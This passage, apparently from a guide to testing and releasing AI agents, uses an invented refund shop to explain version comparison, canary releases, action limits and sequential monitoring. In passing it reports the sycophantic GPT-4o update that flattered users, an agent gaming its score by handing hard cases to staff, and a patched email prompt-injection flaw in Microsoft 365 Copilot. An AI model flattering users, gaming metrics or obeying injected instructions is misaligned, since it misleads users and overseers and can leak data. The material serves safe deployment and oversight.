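In another run, the cases used to check the scorer were unrepresentative. They showed a bias of 5 points when the real bias was 25, and the full rule accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The same could happen with disputed returns if the shop checked its scorer only on simple ones.

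All of this comes from a single author's simulation, without a real agent. It supports the rule's arithmetic but does not show that the rule would be useful in a company.

### Small losses that add up

If each new version of the shop's agent is allowed to score 2 points lower than the one before, five updates can all pass their tests and still leave the agent 10 points worse than the original. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this problem "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In their simulations, it occurred regularly under simple approval rules that didn't control errors across the whole series of updates. Stricter rules that did control those errors limited it and still approved most of the useful updates.

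Lonkar solves this by comparing protected capabilities with a fixed reference version instead of the latest one. If the shop compares all five updates with 5e0b, no update that passes will be more than 2 points worse than 5e0b, except in rare cases when the test is wrong.

A fixed reference doesn't protect improvements, though. If the agent has become 8 points better than 5e0b at paying valid claims, the next update could lose 10 points and still pass. The shop could prevent this by also comparing each update with the latest version, but updates would then have more ways to fail.

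The reference can't stay the same forever either, because the provider will eventually retire its model. Before that happens, the shop needs a bridge test, which compares the proposed new reference with the old one on fresh cases and has its own margin. If *ε* is the margin for ordinary updates and *ρ*₁, …, *ρ*ₖ are the margins of the bridge tests so far, then

total loss since the first reference ≤ *ε* + *ρ*₁ + … + *ρ*ₖ.

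With a 2-point margin for updates and 1 point for each bridge test, the agent can be at most 3 points worse than 5e0b after one change of reference and 7 points worse after five. The losses still add up, but the shop knows the largest possible total and can set a limit on it in advance.

The sum is only valid if the measure and the mix of requests stay the same. Once the shop starts selling event tickets, points lost before that change are no longer comparable with points lost after it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same objection to earlier methods for preventing bio-creep, because their error control assumes that the data don't change over time.

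### Changes that an equal score hides

Two versions can get the same score while treating many customers differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the usefulness of deployed AI systems against their costs and risks, propose a simple measure of behavioural drift:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as paying, refusing or asking staff. *D* is the share of requests for which the two versions choose different types of outcome.

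Suppose the shop runs both versions on 1,000 saved requests. The new version refuses 15 valid claims that the old one paid, and pays 15 that the old one wrongly refused. The number of correct decisions is the same, but *D* is 3%, and the shop can read the 30 requests on which the versions disagree.

Suppose that in another 20 requests, each customer bought two pairs of shoes and returned one. The old version refunds one pair and the new version refunds both. Both versions choose to pay, so *D* stays at 3% and misses 20 wrong payments. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect such changes and recommend scoring correctness as well. They ran no experiments, so it is unclear how much drift should worry anyone. The shop could first run the old version twice on the same requests to get a baseline, since *D* will probably not be zero even then.

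### Reused test cases

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set. The permanent set is useful for spotting changes, but it gradually becomes useless as evidence that the agent is good, because engineers write instructions to fix the cases the agent fails.

Under Lonkar's rule, cases are no longer fresh for a version once somebody uses their results to improve it. The shop can then move them to the permanent set and draw new ones from its 10,000 requests a day. The main expense is establishing the right answer to each new case.

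In medicine, new test cases may require new patients. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, describe in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) how developers can safely test many modifications on the same data. One existing method reports results only in coarse steps, so that developers can't tune their software to individual cases, and divides the allowed error rate among all the modifications. This is needlessly strict when successive versions are very similar. The new methods take the similarity into account and approve considerably more good updates while controlling the rate of bad approvals.

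### Random variation between runs

An agent can fail a case today that it passed yesterday, even if nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, in twelve configurations. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The variation remained even with the model's temperature set to zero, which should in theory make its output deterministic. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

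If the shop runs each version once and the new one scores 2 points lower, it can't tell whether the update or chance caused the drop. At the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, it takes about 9 runs per version to detect a 2-point change with 80% probability, and 36 to detect a 1-point change. These figures are for coding tasks and fairly weak models, so the shop should measure its own agent's variation, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also advises.

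Repeated runs average out the agent's randomness, but they don't count as independent cases, and neither do rewordings of the same test case. Ten runs on each of 1,500 cases therefore can't be entered in the Hoeffding formula as 15,000 independent cases.

### When the sample is too expensive

The safe default is to keep the old version. Zhang and colleagues built this default into their procedure and tested it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The procedure rejected every update, including those in a series where further training had raised average accuracy. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit, too few for the Hoeffding bound to rule out a loss smaller than about 40 points, and their margin was 3 points. Rejecting every update avoids releasing a worse version, but it wouldn't help the shop if the old version had a known flaw or the provider was about to retire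 its model.

The shop can often use fewer cases if it chooses a different bound. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions always disagree. Lonkar mentions empirical Bernstein bounds as an alternative that uses the observed variation. If the versions disagreed on only 4% of cases and scored the same overall, the shop would need about 2,100 pairs to rule out a 2-point loss with such a bound, instead of 15,000 with Hoeffding's inequality. The shop should choose the method before the test, for the same reason that it should choose the margin beforehand.

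The shop can also protect fewer capabilities, release less often, or start with a wider margin. With 2,400 pairs, it could rule out a loss of 5 points and then limit the new version to a small share of requests or a lower payment cap. The record should then state that the shop has ruled out a loss of 5 points, so that nobody later reads the result as proof that the new version is as good as the old one.

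## Releasing an agent to fewer users or with smaller action limits

A new version that passes its comparison with the old one still hasn't dealt with a real customer. The shop could first give it a few of the 10,000 daily requests, with less money at stake in each, or switch them all at once.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter on updating online services, describes canarying as testing a change on part of a service for a limited time and checking the results before continuing the rollout. The canary is the part that runs the new version, and the control is the rest, which still runs the old one. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

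In Google's experience, most incidents follow a release of new software or settings. A canary lets a team find some of the defects its tests missed before many people depend on the new version.

### Canaries and similar releases

| Form | Who is affected | Does the new version really act? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | A small part of the work | Yes | The team extends the release or goes back |
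| A/B test | Two groups, often large | Yes | The team keeps the version that works better |
| Shadow run | Nobody | No, software only records what it would have done | The team compares the decisions |
| Staged release | A group that grows in steps | Yes | Everyone has the new version |
| Restricted access | An approved group, or everyone but without some functions | Yes | No planned end |

Google calls canarying effectively an A/B test, since both compare two versions on real users at the same time. But a team may run an A/B test on two versions it already trusts, to learn which one customers prefer, while it runs a canary to look for reasons to stop the rollout.

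A staged release is a series of canaries only if someone evaluates each step before the next one begins. If the shop moved from 1% to 10% to 100% of requests on fixed dates regardless of results, the steps would only delay the harm from a bad version. Restricted access is a lasting safeguard that doesn't automatically end after good results.

A shadow run is the safest of the five because nobody depends on the new version's decisions. Google describes a similar technique called traffic teeing, which sends copies of real requests to the new system and discards its answers. But shadow runs work less well for agents that hold conversations. If the old version asks a customer for an order number when the new one would have asked for a photo, the customer's reply answers a question the new version didn't ask, and the rest of the test follows the old version's conversation. Actions cause the same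 problem, because if the new version decides to pay, the software has to make up a receipt, which then affects what the new version does next.

### Why a small share of requests is not enough

In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests. The overall failure rate is proportional to the share of traffic that version receives, so sending it 5% of the traffic instead of all of it cuts the rate from 20% to 1%. According to a footnote, this calculation covers only the service's availability, not incidents such as a data leak.

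For an agent, such incidents are often the main concern. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an attack with hidden instructions may lead a chatbot to write something misleading, but can lead an agent to run unauthorised code, leak data or take other irreversible actions. They cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

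Suppose the refund agent had a tool that refunds every order in a product recall, and the new version called it by mistake when one customer complained. If the new version handled only 1% of requests, this mistake would be less likely on any given day. But if it happened, the shop would still refund every order in the recall.

The effect of each kind of limit is easy to see in a formula. Let *N* be the number of daily requests, *s* the new version's share of them, *q* the chance that it takes a particular harmful action on a request, and ℓ the loss from one such action. Then

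expected daily loss = *N* · *s* · *q* · ℓ.

Reducing *s* from 100% to 1% divides the expected loss by 100 but leaves ℓ unchanged, so a single mistake on a $200,000 recall still costs $200,000. To reduce ℓ, the shop has to limit what the agent can do, for instance by capping each payment. Removing the recall tool would reduce *q* to zero.

### Choosing the people and the actions

A random sample of customers best represents the whole customer base. The shop should assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version. Otherwise, someone whose claim one version refused could try again and reach the other. Google describes a related problem, where the canary's answer to a client's first request may change the client's second request, which then goes to the control and alters its behaviour.

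Volunteers have agreed to take part and may report problems more readily, but they are probably unlike other customers. Few people who plan to cheat would join a trial if they expected staff to read their conversations. Chosen customers, such as those in one region, are easier to warn and compensate, but their requests may also be unusual. For any group, the number of people matters as well as the percentage. One per cent of the shop's requests is 100 a day, while 1% of a company's 100 million customers is a million people.

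In his adoption procedure, Lonkar lists several ways to limit an agent's actions during a canary, including its tools, the number of tool calls, the data it can use and its running time. For the refund agent, the main options are:

- **Tools:** the shop leaves the ordinary refund tool on and switches off bank transfers.
- **Amount:** the agent may pay at most $50 at a time.
- **Number:** it may make one payment per request, so that it can't pay a $200 claim in four parts.
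- **Approval:** an employee confirms each payment before it takes effect.
- **Duration:** the new version's permission to pay ends automatically on a fixed date.

The harness or another program has to enforce these limits, because an instruction not to pay more than $50 works only if the model obeys it. Human approval is practical for some canaries even when it would be impractical in a full release. An employee who spends two minutes on each request can check 100 requests a day in a little over three hours.

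Action limits also hide mistakes. If the new version misjudges $400 claims, a canary with a $50 cap will not reveal this unless the shop records what the agent would have done with larger claims.

### From candidate to committed version

In Lonkar's procedure, a new version goes through four states:

1. **Candidate.** The team has frozen the version and may no longer tune it.
2. **Audit-passed.** The version has passed the comparison with the old one and every mandatory check, such as those on permissions and spending limits.
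3. **Canary.** It does real work, but with limits on its traffic, permissions, workload or scope.
4. **Committed.** It met the criteria that the team set before the canary began, and it becomes the regular version.

A candidate reaches customers only if it passes its tests. If it then fails during the canary, the team cuts off its access, returns its work to the old version and repairs what damage it can.

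Every canary needs a stop condition and someone with the authority to apply it. Otherwise a team that sees warning signs may spend hours discussing whether they are serious. The stop also has to work quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt model output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop command. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project building its own off switch.

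The version must not change during the canary. If an engineer rewrites the refund agent's instructions on the fifth day, the results so far come from the old version, and the new one has passed no tests. Lonkar therefore treats any altered version as a new candidate, unless the team has separately justified a procedure for learning during use. A canary should also end if the provider changes the model. New customer notes don't restart the canary, but new rules for writing or finding them do, because only the rules are part of the version.

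The rule against changes could frustrate a team that finds a small fault every few days, since it might never complete a 14-day canary. It is usually best to stop the canary for serious faults and fix minor ones in the next version.

Rollback restores the old configuration but doesn't undo payments the agent has already made. Lonkar therefore wants the team to identify irreversible actions before the canary and put stricter controls on them. The team should also rehearse the rollback. If the old version can't read notes that the new one saved in a different format, the team will need a copy of the notes from before the canary.

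Lonkar's procedure has a proven statistical guarantee for the tests before the canary, but not for the canary itself, which applies a different standard.

### Scope and duration for each tier

Before the tests, Lonkar assigns each change to a level of risk, which determines the canary's scope and duration, who must approve it and who may roll it back. Low-impact changes include a new wording that leaves permissions and tools alone. A medium-impact change might alter how the agent searches its memory, and a high-impact one might affect financial work, sensitive data or permission to act outside the company. Lonkar gives no percentages or durations, so the shop has to choose its own:

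| Change to the refund agent | Level | Possible limited release |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded greeting that the model reads | Low | 10% of requests for two days, with the usual $500 limit |
| A new rule for finding customer notes | Medium | 5% of requests for a week, with a $100 limit |
| A new model | High | A shadow run, then 1% of requests for 14 days, with a $50 limit |

A riskier change needs a smaller and longer canary. The smaller size limits how fast the agent can do damage, and the extra time allows delayed consequences, such as customers' complaints, to appear. Longer canaries also limit how often the shop can update the agent. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping ones can contaminate each other's results, and notes that a company with daily releases can't give each one a week. With 14-day canaries, the shop could run at most 26 a year, which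 is enough if it groups its edits into monthly releases.

The kind of action matters as much as the level. Lonkar suggests that sending a small share of traffic to the new version may be enough for a read-only agent that writes summaries. An agent that changes records or starts work in other systems may instead need a shadow run or human approval. Even a read-only agent may need limits on the data it can read.

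*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. It surveys agents that help run large online services, for example by finding the cause of an outage. It orders the evidence for such agents from least to most realistic: stored data, replays of past incidents, sandboxes, shadow runs, and canaries with narrow, reversible actions. A result supports claims about an agent only up to the most realistic setting in which it was tested.

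By this standard, the evidence for agents that act is limited. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues examined, 14 only advised people, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes. One of those two had been tested in a user study and the other in interactive test environments, but neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in real operation.

Zhao and colleagues also say a company can withdraw an agent's wider authority. If the agent takes more unsupported actions, or its monitoring data change, they would return it to a shadow run until replays and canaries provide new evidence.

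### Customer support at Nubank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank releases agents that answer its customers. New versions start as canaries in Google's sense, with 1% to 5% of traffic, while the team watches customer satisfaction, errors, handovers to staff and the share of problems that customers resolve without staff.

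The team first released every variant of an agent for questions about card deliveries (ten or eleven variants; the paper gives both numbers) to 1% of customers, then raised the share. The first variant could search a knowledge base and pass customers to a person, but couldn't take any action on their accounts. Later variants could track deliveries and finally order a replacement card. Releases to larger shares of customers served as A/B tests. Compared with earlier variants, the agent's satisfaction score rose by 37 percentage points and the share of customers who needed no staff rose by 29 points.

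These live results are encouraging, but they measure how well the agents served customers, not how often they took a wrong action. Satisfaction would be an especially poor measure for the refund agent, because customers who get a refund they aren't owed are likely to be satisfied. Gupta and colleagues also warn that an agent can improve its score by passing hard cases to staff, so the shop should track the number of handovers too.

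### GitHub's steps towards direct writes

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* gives automated workflows more authority in four steps. At first, a workflow only writes reports. In "staged" mode, it previews the changes it would make. In "shadow evaluation", it makes real changes to a separate, temporary copy. Finally, it changes the live system directly.

GitHub's terms are confusing because its "staged" mode is what others call a shadow run, while its "shadow evaluation" makes real writes to a separate target. The staged preview shows whether the workflow makes sensible decisions. Shadow evaluation tests whether it can carry them out correctly, for instance without making the same change twice. The shop could do the same with a test payment system that processes complete refunds without moving any money.

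GitHub also recommends saving each prediction when the workflow makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs later, and recording who or what made each correction. The shop can then distinguish an employee reversing a refund, which may mean the agent was wrong, from a nightly script closing the case, which is not evidence about the agent's decision.

The workflow doesn't change the live system in the first three steps, so none of them is a canary. The last step goes straight to full production writes. An agent that handles money would benefit from a canary before that step, since even a very good copy of the live system doesn't contain real customers.

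### Canaries on a robot arm

A company with one robot can't release a change to 1% of its users first. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the change to one skill, such as grasping, and to a short observation period. The new version of the skill first passes a set of checks and a shadow run. It then becomes provisionally active, and the system either adopts it or returns to the old version.

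They ran 100 such canaries on a simulated robot arm, each with a 30-second observation period. In 50 other runs, they crashed the monitoring software during the canary, and the system restored the old version every time. Without the crash-handling code, the new version stayed active and unmonitored in all 50 runs. The shop should likewise make sure that a monitoring failure sends all requests back to the old refund agent.

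The experiments show that the software switches versions reliably, but not that 30 seconds is long enough to notice a dangerous grip. They involved no physical robot. A single arm also can't run both versions at once, so it has no control group. Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky because other conditions may change along with the version.

ICAN-Deploy also keeps the robot's identity hash the same throughout, because the hash covers the names of its skills but not their versions. The owner therefore doesn't need a new certificate for every update. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a later version of a skill could behave quite differently under the same identity, for example by using more force. So an unchanged hash is not evidence that old test results still apply.

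### Pilots, stages and restricted access

Anthropic first piloted its browser agent, which can click and type on websites for a user, in August 2025. It admitted a limited group of users and restricted the agent's actions by blocking some categories of website. The limit on users made the pilot the first step of a staged release. If a block on certain websites stays in place after a pilot, it counts as restricted access.

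A clearer case of restricted access is OpenAI's September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, which was widely available but had its full cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. The concern was what people outside that group might do with those abilities, so even a month without trouble among the testers would have been weak evidence for giving everyone access.

In its account of November 2026, OpenAI describes releasing models in three stages. Models run in sandboxes during research, employees use them for practical work during internal deployment, and other people and organisations get access during external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

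OpenAI's internal stage involves far fewer people than a public release, but the models can still take a wide range of actions. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to IT之家, employees using them internally can give them access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. A few hundred employees with such an agent could cause more damage than a million customers whose agent can only answer questions. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

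### The refund agent's canary

The invented shop wants to give its refund agent a new model. The new version has passed its tests, but it makes payments that the shop may never recover, so the shop plans a canary:

| Part of the plan | Setting |
|---|---|
| Share | 1% of requests, about 100 a day, from randomly chosen customers |
| Control | Version 5e0b, which handles all other requests |
| Amount and number | At most $50 per payment and one payment per request |
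| Tools | The ordinary refund tool, without bank transfers |
| Larger claims | Staff decide them, and the software records what the agent would have done |
| Duration | 14 days, or about 1,400 requests |
| Immediate stop | A payment above $50, a second payment on one request, money sent to the wrong account, a monitoring failure or a changed identifier |
| Authority to stop | The software automatically, or the manager on duty |

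About 5% of requests are for more than $50, so staff would receive about five a day from this group and spend ten minutes on them. They should decide each request before they see the agent's decision, so that it doesn't influence them. By the end, the shop would have about 70 large requests on which to compare the agent's decisions with the staff's.

Fourteen days include two weekends, when customers may behave differently. Google also recommends that a canary last at least as long as the system takes to complete one piece of work. If the warehouse needs a week to check a returned parcel, it will have finished checking only the first week's refunds by the fourteenth day. The shop would have to keep the new version at 1% for another week before deciding.

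The monitoring has to track the two versions' errors separately. If the new version wrongly paid 5 of its 100 requests a day, the error rate for all 10,000 requests would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, which nobody would notice. For a fair comparison, the new version's error rate should be compared with 5e0b's on requests for $50 or less during the same two weeks. Each version also needs its own copy of the customer notes. Otherwise, a mistaken note by the new version, such as "all refunds approved", could lead the old one to make a wrong payment.

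The agent's identifier covers its permissions, including its usual $500 limit. If engineers lowered that limit to $50 for the canary and raised it again afterwards, the identifier would change twice, and each change would create a new candidate. They can avoid this by leaving the agent's own limit at $500, as tested, and enforcing the temporary $50 cap in the payment service. The agent may then promise a customer an $80 payment that the payment service rejects, so the shop should test beforehand that the agent handles the rejection properly and passes the customer to staff.

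If the canary succeeds, the shop has live evidence for payments of up to $50. It should then lift the temporary cap but keep the share at 1%, and increase the share only after the larger payments have also gone well. If it changed both at once and losses rose, it would be harder to tell whether the larger payments or the added customers had caused the rise.

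## What a limited release can detect and how much harm it can allow

The invented refund agent's canary handles about 1,400 requests in 14 days. If the new version wrongly paid the $50 maximum on every one of them, the shop would lose

1,400 × $50 = $70,000.

With a full release and the usual $500 limit, the worst case for a single day is 10,000 × $500 = $5 million, so the canary limits damage very effectively. Its $70,000 maximum depends only on the cap working, not on an estimate of how often the agent fails. The canary is much worse at finding faults, because a rare fault has few chances to appear in 1,400 requests.

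### What 1,400 clean requests can show

If the canary ends without an unauthorised refund, the formula for clean results gives the shop 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.21%. At full volume, that rate could still mean about 21 unauthorised refunds a day, but the shop accepts only five.

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would cause about one wrong refund a day at full volume. The canary would miss it with probability

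(1 − 0.0001)^1,400 ≈ 87%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the shop would need about 30,000 requests, or 300 days at 100 requests a day.

| The fault occurs once in | Wrong refunds a day at full volume | Chance that the canary misses it | Days at 1% for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 100 | Under 0.001% | 3 |
| 1,000 requests | 10 | 25% | 30 |
| 10,000 requests | 1 | 87% | 300 |
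| 100,000 requests | 0.1 | 99% | 3,000 |

A canary with 21% of the traffic would handle 30,000 requests in 14 days, with a worst-case loss of $1.5 million. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests would cause about three wrong refunds in that time, costing at most $150 in total. The worst case matters only if the version fails on a large share of requests. A few days at 1% of traffic are enough to discover such a failure, which is a good reason to release in stages.

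Before the canary, the new version had to pass about 6,000 test cases without an unauthorised refund, so the number of canary requests, another 1,400 without one, adds little evidence. These requests are useful because they come from real customers, who may ask for things the test writers never thought of.

These figures assume the shop notices every failure. If it noticed only half, a canary with no known failures would be consistent with about 43 wrong refunds a day instead of 21.

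### Requests that fail together

The calculation also assumes that requests are independent. Lonkar warns that cases from the same user or session may depend on one another, and that a team that counts them separately will understate its uncertainty.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose the agent pays without proof of return whenever the warehouse's system is down, which happens on one day in 30 on average. The chance that a 14-day canary includes no such day is (29/30)¹⁴, or 62%. Doubling the share to 200 requests a day wouldn't help, because the shop's sample is effectively 14 days rather than 1,400 requests. The shop would have to run the canary for 89 days to have a 95% chance of including such a day.

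Correlated failures also leave less time to react. An average of 21 wrong refunds a day could mean none for 29 days and then 630 in one day.

### Faults above the limit

The $50 limit keeps the worst-case loss low, but it also keeps the canary from detecting faults that appear only in larger refunds. Recording what the agent would have done with larger requests partly makes up for this, but the canary includes only about 70 of them. Even if the agent got them all right, it could still be wrong on up to 4.2% of large requests. At full volume, with 500 large requests a day, that would mean up to 21 wrong refunds a day, worth up to $10,500. The recorded decisions also don't show what the agent would do after deciding, for instance if a payment failed halfway through.

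A low limit may also keep criminals away. If an elaborate fraud can earn only $50, few people will attempt one, so attacks may begin only after the limit rises.

Each increase of the limit is therefore a new test and needs its own duration and stop conditions. If the shop raised the limit to $500 and kept sending the new version a random 1% of requests, the worst-case loss over 14 days would rise to $700,000, but only about 70 requests would test the larger payments. The shop would learn more by sending the new version a fifth of the requests above $50 and no others. The new version would still handle 100 requests a day, with the same worst-case loss, but all 1,400 would test larger payments. A clean result would then rule out a rate above about one wrong large refund a day.

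### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A limited release can also produce clear results while measuring the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

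Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI says its expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

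OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By 27 April it saw a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

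A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by measuring users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter was likely to do well.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. A company that dropped every version that felt slightly off to someone would also reject many good ones, but OpenAI could have postponed the launch until someone had turned the testers' unease into a test. Sycophancy was already a known concept, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

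The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a late-March version that was also sycophantic, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing two versions can only show which is worse, so a fault is harder to detect when the control shares it.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

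- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the process and improve its offline and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase for users who chose to take part.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

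The promise to measure sycophancy is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new main model in offline tests, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added new tests, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the default model's August and October versions. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October update and reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

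This is good evidence that OpenAI began to measure what it had missed. But the company produced all the figures itself and had used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5, so an independent test would be more convincing. Better scores also don't show whether expert testers could now stop a launch that users liked. The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

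### Looking at the results every day

A team running a canary wants to check the results often so that it can stop a bad version early. But an ordinary statistical test has its stated error rate only if the team runs it once, on a sample size fixed beforehand. Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop tested for a difference at the 5% level after each of the 14 days, and its two versions were equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm would be a little over 20%.

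The problem gets worse with more looks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulated 100 canaries, each comparing two identical versions, with data arriving request by request as at Netflix. The versions were compared after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 for each version. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 canaries, while a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found the same pattern in simulated surveys, where a sequential method kept false positives below 5%.

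Checking results repeatedly can also let a bad version pass. Suppose the shop restarts its count after each failure and ends the canary once it has seen 1,400 clean requests in a row. A version that would make 21 wrong refunds a day at full volume has a 5% chance of passing a canary of fixed length, but under the restart rule it will eventually pass, after 89 days on average. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021), a review of online experiments, warns that unadjusted monitoring raises the rates of both false positives and false negatives.

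*Always Valid Inference* (2015) defined test results that remain valid whenever the user decides to stop. One way to construct such a test is as a series of imaginary bets. The shop starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each request that the agent's failure rate is below some level *u*. Let *Z*ᵢ be 1 if request *i* fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let *λ*, between 0 and 1, be the size of the bets. After *t* requests, the capital is

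*E*ₜ = (1 + *λ*(*u* − *Z*₁)) × … × (1 + *λ*(*u* − *Z*ₜ)).

If the true failure rate is *u* or higher, the bets make no money on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the shop checks it. If the capital reaches 20, the shop can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below *u*.

For *u* = 0.214% and *λ* = 1, this takes about 1,400 clean requests, the same number as in the ordinary calculation, but a single failure wipes out almost all the capital. With *λ* = ½, the shop needs about 2,800 clean requests. Each failure then halves the capital, and recovering that loss takes about 650 more clean requests. The shop should choose *λ* before the canary starts. It can also bet in the opposite direction to get an alarm when the rate is too high.

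Sequential tests can detect problems very quickly when there is enough data. Lindon and colleagues describe a Netflix canary in which the test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it detected a bug that stopped videos from playing on several devices after about 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or longer. The shop can't expect such speed from 100 requests a day. For its most serious failures, it is better off with the fixed stop conditions in its plan, which need no statistics. One such condition ends the canary at the first payment to a wrong account.

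### Failures of a new kind

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) estimates the chance that the next request will reveal a new kind of failure, because a team can fix, or at least prepare for, the failures it has already seen.

The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If seven kinds of failure each appeared once in the refund agent's canary, the estimate would be 7/1,400, or 0.5%. At full volume, about 50 requests a day would then produce a kind of failure the shop had never seen. Li and colleagues combine many series of bets, with different sizes and starting points, into an upper bound that stays valid while the team keeps checking it.

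A test of the method used real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge identified the failures and software sorted them into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. Broader categories would probably have required fewer sessions. Still, the result suggests that 1,400 requests are a small sample for an agent that can fail in many ways.

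The method counts a $5 mistake the same as a disaster. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that no sampling method can limit the expected cost of unseen failures if an extremely rare one can do unlimited harm. Suppose the agent wrongly refunded a $200,000 product recall once in a million requests. At full volume this would happen about every 100 days and cost $2,000 a day on average, but the canary would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. The shop should block such irreversible actions or have a person approve each one, instead of relying on a canary to show that they are safe.

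### Volunteers and delayed harm

Running a canary on volunteers can make the new version look safer than it is. Suppose 2% of all requests are attempted frauds and the new version pays one in ten of them, causing 20 wrong refunds a day at full volume. A canary with randomly chosen customers would miss this fault 6% of the time, but one with volunteers would miss it 76% of the time if only 0.2% of their requests were attempted frauds.

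Li and colleagues show how to correct for such differences by giving more weight to the kinds of request that are too rare in the sample. But the tester has to know how much rarer they are. The shop knows this for large claims, but not for frauds, because it can't tell in advance who is cheating.

When harm takes time to appear, a limited release yields fewer known outcomes. With warehouse checks running a week behind, the shop knows the outcome of only about 700 requests by the fourteenth day. Even if none of those failed, the agent could still make about 43 wrong refunds a day at full volume. Unusual tool calls can give an earlier warning here too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that many failures are visible in an agent's sequence of actions but not in its final answer.

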